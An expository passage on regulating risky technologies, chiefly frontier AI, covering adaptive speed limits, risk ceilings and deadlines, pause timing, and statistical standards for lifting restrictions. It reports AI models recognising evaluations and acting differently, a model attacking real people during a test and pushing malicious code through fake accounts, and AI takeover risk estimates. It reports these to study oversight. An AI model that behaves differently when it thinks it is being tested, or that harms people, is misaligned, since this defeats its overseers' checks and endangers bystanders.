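A firm might still go slowly in the hope of winning better terms. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain why this fails in a simpler version of the model, where all learning comes from scaling up. The firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so if the firm stops, the regulator infers that anyone with the firm's information and society's interests would have stopped already. The regulator therefore has no reason to be more lenient.

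### What "time-consistent" leaves out

In *Technology Speed Limits*, a scheme is time-consistent if, after any sequence of events, including unexpected ones, the regulator cannot replace the rest of it with something that does at least as well with every possible firm and better with some. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a regulator with a strong opinion about one firm could prefer a different scheme. If they became convinced that the firm knew for certain whether its technology was safe, they would lift the limit, since the firm would then expand only a safe technology. The theorem does not rule this out, because lifting the limit would be disastrous with a firm that knew less.

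The model assumes that the regulator always values the same outcomes and discounts the future at a constant rate. It therefore leaves out the impatience, elections and lobbying that can lead later regulators to relax a restriction too soon. In the example, a regulator who came to count only a tenth of the harm, as the firm does, would value going to full scale at once at 12 and starting with a trial at about 10.5, so they would raise the limit in the first year without waiting for the test. This policy would also be an adaptive speed limit, and it would be time-consistent by the regulator's new standards.

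The result therefore removes the need for commitment only where the problem is the firm's behaviour. An honest regulator can choose each limit when the time comes and still follow the best plan. A legislature that expects a captured regulator would still have to write the conditions for raising the limit into law, and rely on someone other than the regulator to judge whether the technology has met them.

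The model also leaves out the early investment by firms that led the official to lift the restriction in the plant example. In *Technology Speed Limits*, a firm's only irreversible step is to scale up the technology, and the limit covers that step. If an AI developer could build data centres freely while a limit applied only to the models it trained in them, an official could again be tempted to lift the restriction.

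### What the regulator has to know

A speed limit needs a measure of scale that the regulator can check. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But developers can also improve models with better training methods. If a new method halved the operations needed for a given level of ability, the same limit would allow more capable models than before, even though the regulator had learned nothing about their safety. To keep ability at the same level, the regulator would have to halve the limit.

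The guarantee also requires the firm to know at least as much as the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo give examples in which the firm sees the same evidence earlier or has additional evidence. But a regulator may know more, for instance if it collects incident reports from several companies or receives intelligence about misuse. A firm that lacked some of the regulator's reassuring evidence might go too slowly, and its caution would no longer show that society should hold back. The regulator could solve this problem by publishing its evidence, unless it had to keep that evidence secret.

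The firm must also be at least as willing to take risks as society. A firm that was liable for all the harm but captured little of the benefit could be too cautious, and a maximum scale would not make it go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat several firms racing each other as one firm with a greater appetite for risk, so the model does not cover limiting one firm while its rivals continue.

Finally, the worst case covers the regulator's uncertainty about the firm but not mistakes about the technology. The regulator assumes the worst about what the firm might learn, but needs exact probabilities for the danger and for what the regulator itself will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension between these two attitudes to uncertainty. If the regulator's starting probability of danger is too low, the limit will be too high, and the theorem does not protect against that.

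### How fast should the limit rise?

The two theorems do not say how cautious the first limits should be. That depends partly on where the evidence will come from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider only learning by waiting. In their model, a new technology can spread through many sectors but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely, so adoption should typically start slowly and then accelerate. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, by contrast, a period without a disaster was a reason to tighten the restriction.

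In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. Faster growth calls for more caution because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits are growing quickly. By their formula, the faster-growing technology should enter its first sector sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

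Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could make firms adopt the technology at the right time. Firms in their model have no private information, so the problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo found does not arise.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies learning by doing, in which wider use makes society more likely to discover any harm. If adoption can be reversed, this learning is a reason to adopt sooner. Suppose a technology always brings benefits of 10 a year but, if it is dangerous, also does 100 a year of damage. Without learning, adopting it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 10%. If one year of full use would reveal whether it is dangerous, adopting it for that year, and for a second year only if it proves safe, is worthwhile up to a probability of about 18%.

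Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes a regulator who would otherwise have allowed full use more cautious. A regulator who would otherwise have refused may allow some use in order to learn. Laboratory evidence gives neither regulator a reason to speed up adoption.

In the two-year example, the right first limit can depend on whether the test requires a trial. Suppose that a trial of a dangerous technology causes a loss of 20 a year instead of 6. Starting with the trial is now worth −0.8 + 5.6 − 3.44 = 1.36. If the test can be done without a trial, waiting for it is worth 5.6, so the first limit should be zero. If the test requires a trial, waiting is worth nothing, so the regulator should allow the trial even though they expect it to do more harm than good in its first year.

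In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo make a similar judgement about a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They write that the call now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them. The second reason is an example of learning by doing. The absence of significant harm is a weaker reason, because a period without disaster also produces weak optimism in their own earlier model.

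## Can a regulator promise to limit both danger and delay?

An adaptive speed limit handles uncertainty about how a firm will learn of a technology's dangers. With AI, nobody knows how productive safety research will be either. Yet under some proposals for slowing AI, a regulator would promise both to keep the danger below a stated level and to finish before a rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises.

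The first promise is a risk ceiling, which limits the danger of catastrophe in any month. The second is a development deadline, which limits how many months regulation may delay any level of AI ability. A short delay is enough to satisfy the ceiling if safety research is productive, but the same ceiling may require years of delay if it isn't. The regulator has to announce both limits before finding out how productive the research will be.

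### The proposals behind the model

Gan's scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which a group of AI forecasters suggests four ways for the US government to slow the leading companies:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- compute floors, which are minimum shares of computing power for particular uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
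- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a cap on risk, such as 1% a month for each company, with outside assessors estimating the risk

The group thinks the risk cap would work best if the government ran it well. It would also be the hardest to run, because companies would press the assessors for low estimates and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

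To illustrate the cap, the AI Futures Project supposes that at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75% without the cap and about 40% with it. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. These figures are the group's judgments, not measurements, and it gives some of them only "for the sake of example". Gan points out that other estimates of the danger are much lower. In surveys of AI researchers, the medians range from 5% to 10%.

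### Two kinds of danger

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a 1 − e^(−H) probability of catastrophe. For example, a hazard of 0.05 a month gives a probability of about 5% over one month and 45% over a year.

Part of the danger comes from having a model in use, because it could act against its developers' wishes on any day. This state hazard grows with the time spent at each level of ability. The rest is step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far developers advance, regardless of their speed. If they took twice as long over the same advance and learned nothing, the total state hazard would double and the step hazard would stay the same, making a catastrophe more likely.

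Delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Gan represents what they have learned as a stock of safety knowledge, S. At ability level F, the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard and k is the step hazard per unit of ability gained. Each extra 0.69 of S halves the hazard of every later model.

The regulator doesn't know how fast S will grow. Gan chooses a "fitted" rate that reproduces the fall from 75% to 40%, assuming the cap works like a year-long pause at the start. At this rate, a company that uses 5% of its computing power for safety research removes 8.3% of the later hazard each month. Using all of it for safety makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish.

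### How much time the ceiling needs

The ceiling in the scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month at the fitted rate, so each halving takes 2.9 months. Since the natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05, the minimum time is

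4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline is 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus 12 months of delay. At half the fitted rate, the minimum rises to 34.4 months, which is past the deadline. The two promises conflict whenever the rate is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted rate. A regulator who cannot rule out a rate that low cannot guarantee both promises, however they arrange the pauses.

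Passing this test does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves out step hazard and is based on using all computing power for safety research for 30 months, with none left for developing the final model.

### Learning first, then developing

Gan shows that a simple plan comes fairly close to the minimum. For the first 12 months, the company stops advancing and spends all its computing power on safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so the company has four times as much at each stage as it would have had without the delay. Development therefore takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety research.

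Under this plan, the regulator can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted rate. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the fitted rate, compared with 75% in the original full-speed scenario. Because customers get no service until month 30, they lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had over five years. The loss is this small only because most of the value comes after development has finished.

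Gan leaves open whether some other plan could keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69. The results also depend on whether research with early models continues to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, the plan would need productivity of about 1.07. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the plan would need only 0.59, but customers would lose 43% of their five-year services. The assumed 75% chance of catastrophe matters less, because the required productivity would stay the same if that chance were lower and the regulator tightened the ceiling in proportion.

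### Which promise gives way?

Suppose that the company follows this plan, and after a year the regulator finds that safety research is only half as productive as the fitted rate. One of the promises must now fail. Gan's formulas give roughly these results for the two choices:

| | Delay | Highest hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the deadline and start developing now | 12 months | 0.18 a month | Just over 20% |
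| Keep the ceiling and go on learning first | 22.5 months | 0.049 a month | About 8% |

If the rule doesn't say which promise comes first, the official in charge when they conflict will decide. By then, customers will have gone a year without service and the rival will be closer, while most of the danger will still be more than a year away. An official who wanted to start developing could also exaggerate how well the research had gone, because research productivity is hard to measure. The regulator should write into the rule which promise it will relax, and by how much, before these pressures arise.

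The AI Futures Project suggests relaxing the risk cap if China accelerates, and speeding up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Such a rule should specify how close the rival must be before the cap rises, and how far it may rise.

The rule can also allow less delay if safety research goes well. If the research turns out to be as productive as the fitted rate implies, the company can stop learning after 7.5 months, serve customers while it develops the final model, and still satisfy the ceiling. This would sacrifice 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%. The two plans are identical for the first 7.5 months, so a contingent rule could start with the more cautious one and switch if the evidence was strong enough. Switching would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%, because the less cautious plan only just meets the ceiling.

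### Ceilings compared with fixed shares

With compute floors, the regulator needs no estimate of the hazard. In Gan's version, companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety research and 7.7% on developing stronger models, and the final model arrives 12 months late however productive the safety research is. Gan compares this with a ceiling that companies meet by slowing down only when the hazard reaches the limit. In this comparison, full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe at every level of productivity:

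| Productivity of safety research | Floors: delay | Floors: chance of catastrophe | Ceiling: delay | Ceiling: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling leaves more danger in every row, even though it is meant to limit danger. At the fitted rate, companies carry on as usual until the hazard reaches the ceiling at about month 13, then stay close to it for a long time. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Companies that learned first could meet the same ceiling with a 2% chance of catastrophe, so a regulator who sets a monthly ceiling also has to care how companies meet it. Gan notes that limiting the total hazard over the whole period would bound the chance of catastrophe directly, but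 could conflict with the deadline in the same way.

Floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because slower development means more months spent with dangerous models.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a regulator loses little by committing to constant shares of compute before knowing how safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. This exception may be common, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to involve both safety and capabilities. The Project would require companies to publish their safety work, so that a company using its safety share to improve its models would have to give the results to its competitors.

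The AI Futures Project also objects that fixed shares gain most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak. It would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety research.

### Early or late pauses

Gan values a short pause by setting the hazard it prevents against the hazard it adds. Suppose that safety knowledge grows by m a month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly state hazard of the current model. A month's pause then reduces the total hazard by about

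mA − w.

If 5% of computing power goes to safety research, the net benefit of a pause at the start is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development continues, because less of the danger lies ahead and keeping the current model becomes more dangerous. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

The best time for a 12-month pause in this scenario is at the start. If the company moves its development computing power to safety research during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of development, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best pause starts at month 9.2, but waiting for it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

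In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for a late pause. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence might extend that to 1,400 years by curing diseases and ageing. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as x, the chance that it kills everyone, was below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would then be greater than 40.

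Waiting is better than launching at once if safety improves fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom expects the fastest improvement just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then test the system itself. He advises moving quickly to that stage and then slowing down before release. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developers build such a system in five years. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, with slower progress after that. The best pause before release is about nine months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

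These calculations leave out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if their interests count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

The disagreement about timing depends largely on whether a system is dangerous before its launch. In Bostrom's model, the AI risk comes entirely from the launch, so researchers can study a finished system safely. In Gan's scenario, a powerful model is dangerous for as long as it exists, and when development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can reliably contain a system while they test it.

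Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best policy then allows an early launch after good results and requires a longer wait after bad ones. In the five-year scenario, with the initial risk unknown, testing raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increases the risk. Both results improve on the best fixed delay, but only if the people in charge let the test results affect their decision.

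### Pauses that come too early or never end

Bostrom warns that a badly timed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a useful one later. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. In Gan's model, however, a 12-month pause at the start slightly reduces the danger even if safety research achieves nothing, because growing computing power lets the company pass through the dangerous levels of ability more quickly afterwards. This result assumes that the faster advance adds no extra step hazard.

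A short moratorium may also become a permanent ban. Impatience made the regulator in an earlier example lift a restriction too soon, but Bostrom explains how it could also keep one in place indefinitely. Officials who give too much weight to the immediate risk of a launch could put it off every time the date arrived, just as someone who has resolved to swim may balk at the cold water each time they reach the edge. This could happen even if each official was consistent, because if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might prefer to wait for decades.

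The risk that a pause never ends depends on who imposes it. A leading company's pause tends to end once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks the risk is greatest with a strictly enforced international ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue.

A deadline prevents this if it takes priority over the ceiling, because development then resumes on time however great the danger. If the ceiling takes priority, the length of the pause depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If research progressed at a quarter of the fitted rate, learning first would mean a delay of more than five years, and if it achieved nothing, the ceiling would never allow the final model. A legislature that puts the ceiling first should therefore set a date by which somebody must decide whether to renew the restriction.

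## When is new evidence good enough to lift a restriction?

When a restriction comes up for renewal, people who want it lifted can usually point to something new, such as a more precise study, several years without an accident, or a test the technology has passed. In the running example, the restriction should be lifted only if the new evidence lowers the probability of danger from 20% to below 1/11, or about 9%.

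The effect of a piece of evidence on that probability depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the technology is safe than if it is dangerous. The test in the example clears 95% of safe technologies and 10% of dangerous ones, so passing it divides the odds of danger by 9.5. Evidence that is equally likely in either case should not change the odds.

### Sharper estimates

Suppose experts first estimate the probability of danger at 5–35%, and a large study then narrows the range to 14–16%. The midpoint has fallen from 20% to 15%, but the restriction should stay. A less precise study that gave a range of 1–9% would justify lifting it. A law that restricts a technology "until the science is clearer" therefore sets the wrong condition, because clearer science may confirm the danger.

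A more precise estimate may also measure something other than what the rule addresses. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed internal data that Anthropic gave it over about 11 weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That speed affects how long regulators have to react, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the models are.

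In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule based on that threshold might therefore have required the company to respond, even though a rule based on the risk would have let it carry on.

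### Years without an accident

A completely banned technology cannot cause accidents, so a clean record under the ban is no evidence of safety. Under a partial restriction, a clean record is some evidence of safety, but that evidence accumulates slowly, as it did in Guillouet and Martimort's model. If a dangerous technology in limited use has a 5% chance of causing an accident each year, and a safe one never causes any, it takes about 18 years without an accident to lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 20% to below 1/11. If people noticed only half of the accidents, it would take about 36 years.

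How many accidents people notice depends on how hard they look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A set of transcripts it had overlooked contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the first, and the absence of known incidents before either search was hardly evidence at all.

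Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could still be after a series of trials with no failures. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, n trials would pass without a failure at most 5% of the time.

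A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For rare catastrophes, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as one use does good, the benefits outweigh the expected harm only if its probability is below one in a million per use. Showing this takes about three million trials without a catastrophe. If the true rate were two in a million, that many trials would cause six catastrophes on average.

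The rule also applies to periods of time. The risk ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month. If their only evidence were the absence of catastrophes, the companies would need about 61 months without one to show that the hazard was below that level, twice as long as the 30-month deadline.

Engineers often get around this by testing safeguards separately. If a catastrophe can happen only when three safeguards fail together, 300 trials of each without a failure would put each failure rate below about 1%. Multiplying those rates suggests a combined rate of one in a million, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single fault disables all three in one case out of 10,000, the true rate is at least 100 times the calculated rate.

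### When the developer chooses the test

A regulator can act on an imperfect test as long as it does not clear too many dangerous technologies. Let f be the false-clearance rate, the share of dangerous technologies that the test clears. Lifting the restriction on a clear result is then worth

0.76 × 10 − 0.2 × f × 100 = 7.6 − 20f.

This is 5.6 at the 10% rate used so far, and turns negative once f is above 38%.

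The regulator can estimate f only by trying the test on technologies already known to be dangerous. If the test catches 29 out of 29, f is below about 10% with 95% confidence. With AI, researchers may have to build the dangerous examples on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on the company's experience with adversarially designed training processes. Such examples help only if a model that became dangerous by accident would look similar to them.

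Even a good test becomes less useful if the developer can repeat it until the technology passes. If a test wrongly clears dangerous technologies 10% of the time, a dangerous technology has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁵), while a safe one will almost always pass eventually.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a dangerous technology passes | Value of lifting after the first pass |
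|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 41% | −0.2 |

The harm comes from hiding the failures. A regulator who sees one clear result and assumes it was the only attempt will put the probability of danger at 2.6%. If the regulator knew the developer had failed four times first, they would put it above 99%. Requiring developers to register each test before running it, and to report every result, would prevent that mistake.

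In practice, repeated tests are seldom independent. If a test misses a danger because its design is flawed, repeating it will give the same wrong answer, so five passes may be little better evidence than one. If the developer adjusts the product after each failure until it passes, the chance of a false clearance may be higher than 41%.

The developer can also try several versions of a test and publish the best result, which has much the same effect as retrying a single test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic warned that small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged, can change the results of safety tests.

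Evidence from an interested party can also be too thin. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still have been true, but a regulator should not have treated it as a clear result.

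A company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interests. Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company seeking a favourable answer would have had little reason to publish that change.

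### Deciding in advance how often to look

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial before it is finished. Suppose they compare a drug with a placebo, check the data five times, and stop as soon as they see a difference that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. A drug with no effect then has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. The chance would be about 23% with five separate trials, but it is lower here because each check reuses the data from earlier patients.

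Repeatedly checking a trial's results raises the chance of a false positive. To avoid this, researchers write down the number of checks before they enrol anybody, along with the result that would stop the trial at each one, called a stopping boundary. For a trial with five checks, the statistician Stuart Pocock's design requires a p-value below about 1.6% every time, instead of the usual 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a threshold of about 0.0005% and relaxes it to about 4% at the final check. Both keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. An independent committee usually examines the interim data, so that the company that makes the drug cannot react to them.

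The O'Brien–Fleming pattern seems to suit a precautionary restriction better. It allows the restriction to be lifted very early only if the evidence is overwhelming, and it doesn't make the final standard much harder to meet.

Many trials also have a futility boundary, at which researchers should give up because the drug is unlikely to prove effective. If this boundary is binding, the researchers must stop when they reach it. The designers can then set a slightly lower standard for success, because some trials of ineffective drugs will stop before they produce a lucky result. If the researchers carry on anyway, the stated false-positive rate is no longer correct. With a non-binding boundary, the designers set the standard for success as if nobody will stop for futility, so the researchers can ignore the boundary without raising the false-positive rate above the stated level.

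A regulator who wants to keep the overall false-clearance rate at 10% has the same choice:

- Under a binding rule, the developer gets one attempt and a failure ends the process. The test can have a false-clearance rate of 10%, but if a later official gives in and allows four more attempts, the overall rate rises to 41%.
- Under a non-binding rule, the regulator assumes from the start that the developer will use five attempts. Each test must then have a false-clearance rate of about 2.1%. Stopping early is optional, and the overall rate stays at or below 10% whatever the later official does.

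The second rule is safer if later officials may be weak, but a stricter test will usually reject more technologies that are safe. The rule also requires its drafters to know the largest number of attempts anyone will allow.

Neither rule works if the drafters never state what result counts as a pass. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi accepts Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not reached the company's second biological threshold, but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what score would have reached it. If scores rise a little with each model and nobody has fixed a boundary, a company can treat every increase as too small to matter.

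### What METR's review supports

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

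METR's review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Evaluators embedded in the companies may be able to see more.

The review modestly supports allowing continued use of the models it covered. It gives almost no support for lifting a restriction on stronger models, because the main reason for reassurance disappears as capabilities grow. The doubts about monitoring are a reason to keep such a restriction.

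The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters most for a contingent rule. Suppose a process like this one rated 95% of safe systems "low risk", but also 60% of dangerous ones. In the running example, that rating would lower the probability of danger only from 20% to about 14%, so the restriction should stay. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist raised the same concern about Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, asking whether a company that had unknowingly built a deceptive model would have published much the same document.

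Anthropic also uses a form of the argument from a clean record. It takes its experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three, like most other ways of learning from tests, depends on a system behaving in the test as it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found reasons to doubt that systems do. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The finding is part of a wider AISI study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*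 (2026), which concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

To see how this could affect a clear result, suppose that a dangerous system recognises the test with probability a and always behaves well when it does. Otherwise it passes 10% of the time, as before. The false-clearance rate is then

f = a + 0.1(1 − a),

which exceeds 38% once a is above about 31%. The 96% figure is not an estimate of a, because a model may consider that it is in a test without being sure of it or changing what it does. But it shows that a regulator cannot simply assume that a is small.

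Few developers have measured how models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Of these two explanations, only better training would be a reason to relax a restriction.

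Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly what the test measured, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

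It would be risky to dismiss bad results on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

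The payoffs in the example support treating good and bad test results differently. Each percentage point added to the false-clearance rate lowers the payoff by 0.20, while each percentage point added to the share of safe technologies that wrongly fail lowers it by 0.08. If recognition increased both error rates by the same amount, most of the loss would come from dangerous systems that passed. AISI's finding should therefore make a regulator slower to lift a restriction after a good test result. It gives much less reason to impose a new restriction, because it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

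### Who has to prove what

People who argue about the burden of proof often combine two questions: who must produce the evidence, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Developers are usually better placed to produce the evidence because they have the systems, the data and the money. Outsiders currently depend on what the companies choose to share. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the speed of its research. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within that limit. Developers can still pay for the tests if the regulator selects the tests and requires them to report every result.

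The answer to the second question depends on the initial probability of danger. In the example it is 20%, above the break-even point of 9%, so an inconclusive result should leave the restriction in place. If it had been 5%, the same result would have been a reason not to impose a restriction. So a company may reasonably tighten its safeguards on inconclusive evidence, as Anthropic did over biological risk, but a regulator should not lift a justified restriction on evidence of the same quality.

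Critics reply that a standard no evidence could meet amounts to a permanent ban. They are right about demands such as proof that a technology is harmless, since no number of clean trials brings the bound in the rule of three down to zero. Even a standard that some safe technologies can meet may be too strict. Suppose a new test clears only 1% of dangerous technologies but also only 40% of safe ones. Lifting on a clear result is then worth

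0.32 × 10 − 0.002 × 100 = 3.0,

compared with 5.6 for the original test. The stricter test prevents nearly all false clearances, but loses more by blocking safe technologies.

Clinical researchers guard against this by calculating a trial's power, the chance that it will detect a drug that works, and commonly aim for 80% or 90%. The drafters of a restriction could likewise state how likely a safe technology should be to pass their test, along with the highest acceptable chance of passing a dangerous one. If they cannot describe a passing result that a safe technology could plausibly achieve, the restriction is effectively a ban, and they should justify it as a ban.

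Sometimes the evidence supports a ban. If no available test can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the probability of danger stays at 20%, and lifting the restriction is still worth −12. AISI's letter suggests that the most powerful future AI systems may be in this position, since its leaders found no reliable evidence that existing safety mechanisms would control them. The critics' objection is then a reason to fund better tests and set a date for reviewing the standard, because developers who have no way to meet the standard have little reason to look for a way.

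## What happened to earlier restrictions when the evidence changed?

Governments and scientists have restricted risky activities on incomplete evidence for decades, and in several cases much better evidence arrived later. Five examples are the 1970s limits on recombinant DNA research, the US Delaney Clause on cancer-causing food additives, the moratorium on commercial whaling, the European Union's ban on growth hormones in cattle, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals.

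These cases show how a restriction can change or fail to change, but not how often either happens. They are famous partly because people argued about them for so long, so a restriction that officials quietly lifted on time would be unlikely to be included here.

The drafters left their successors very different powers:

| Restriction | Terms at the start | Who could change them |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | A safety level for each type of experiment, with frequent revisions expected but no procedure for making them | The director of the National Institutes of Health |
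| Delaney Clause, 1958 | No food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose | Congress |
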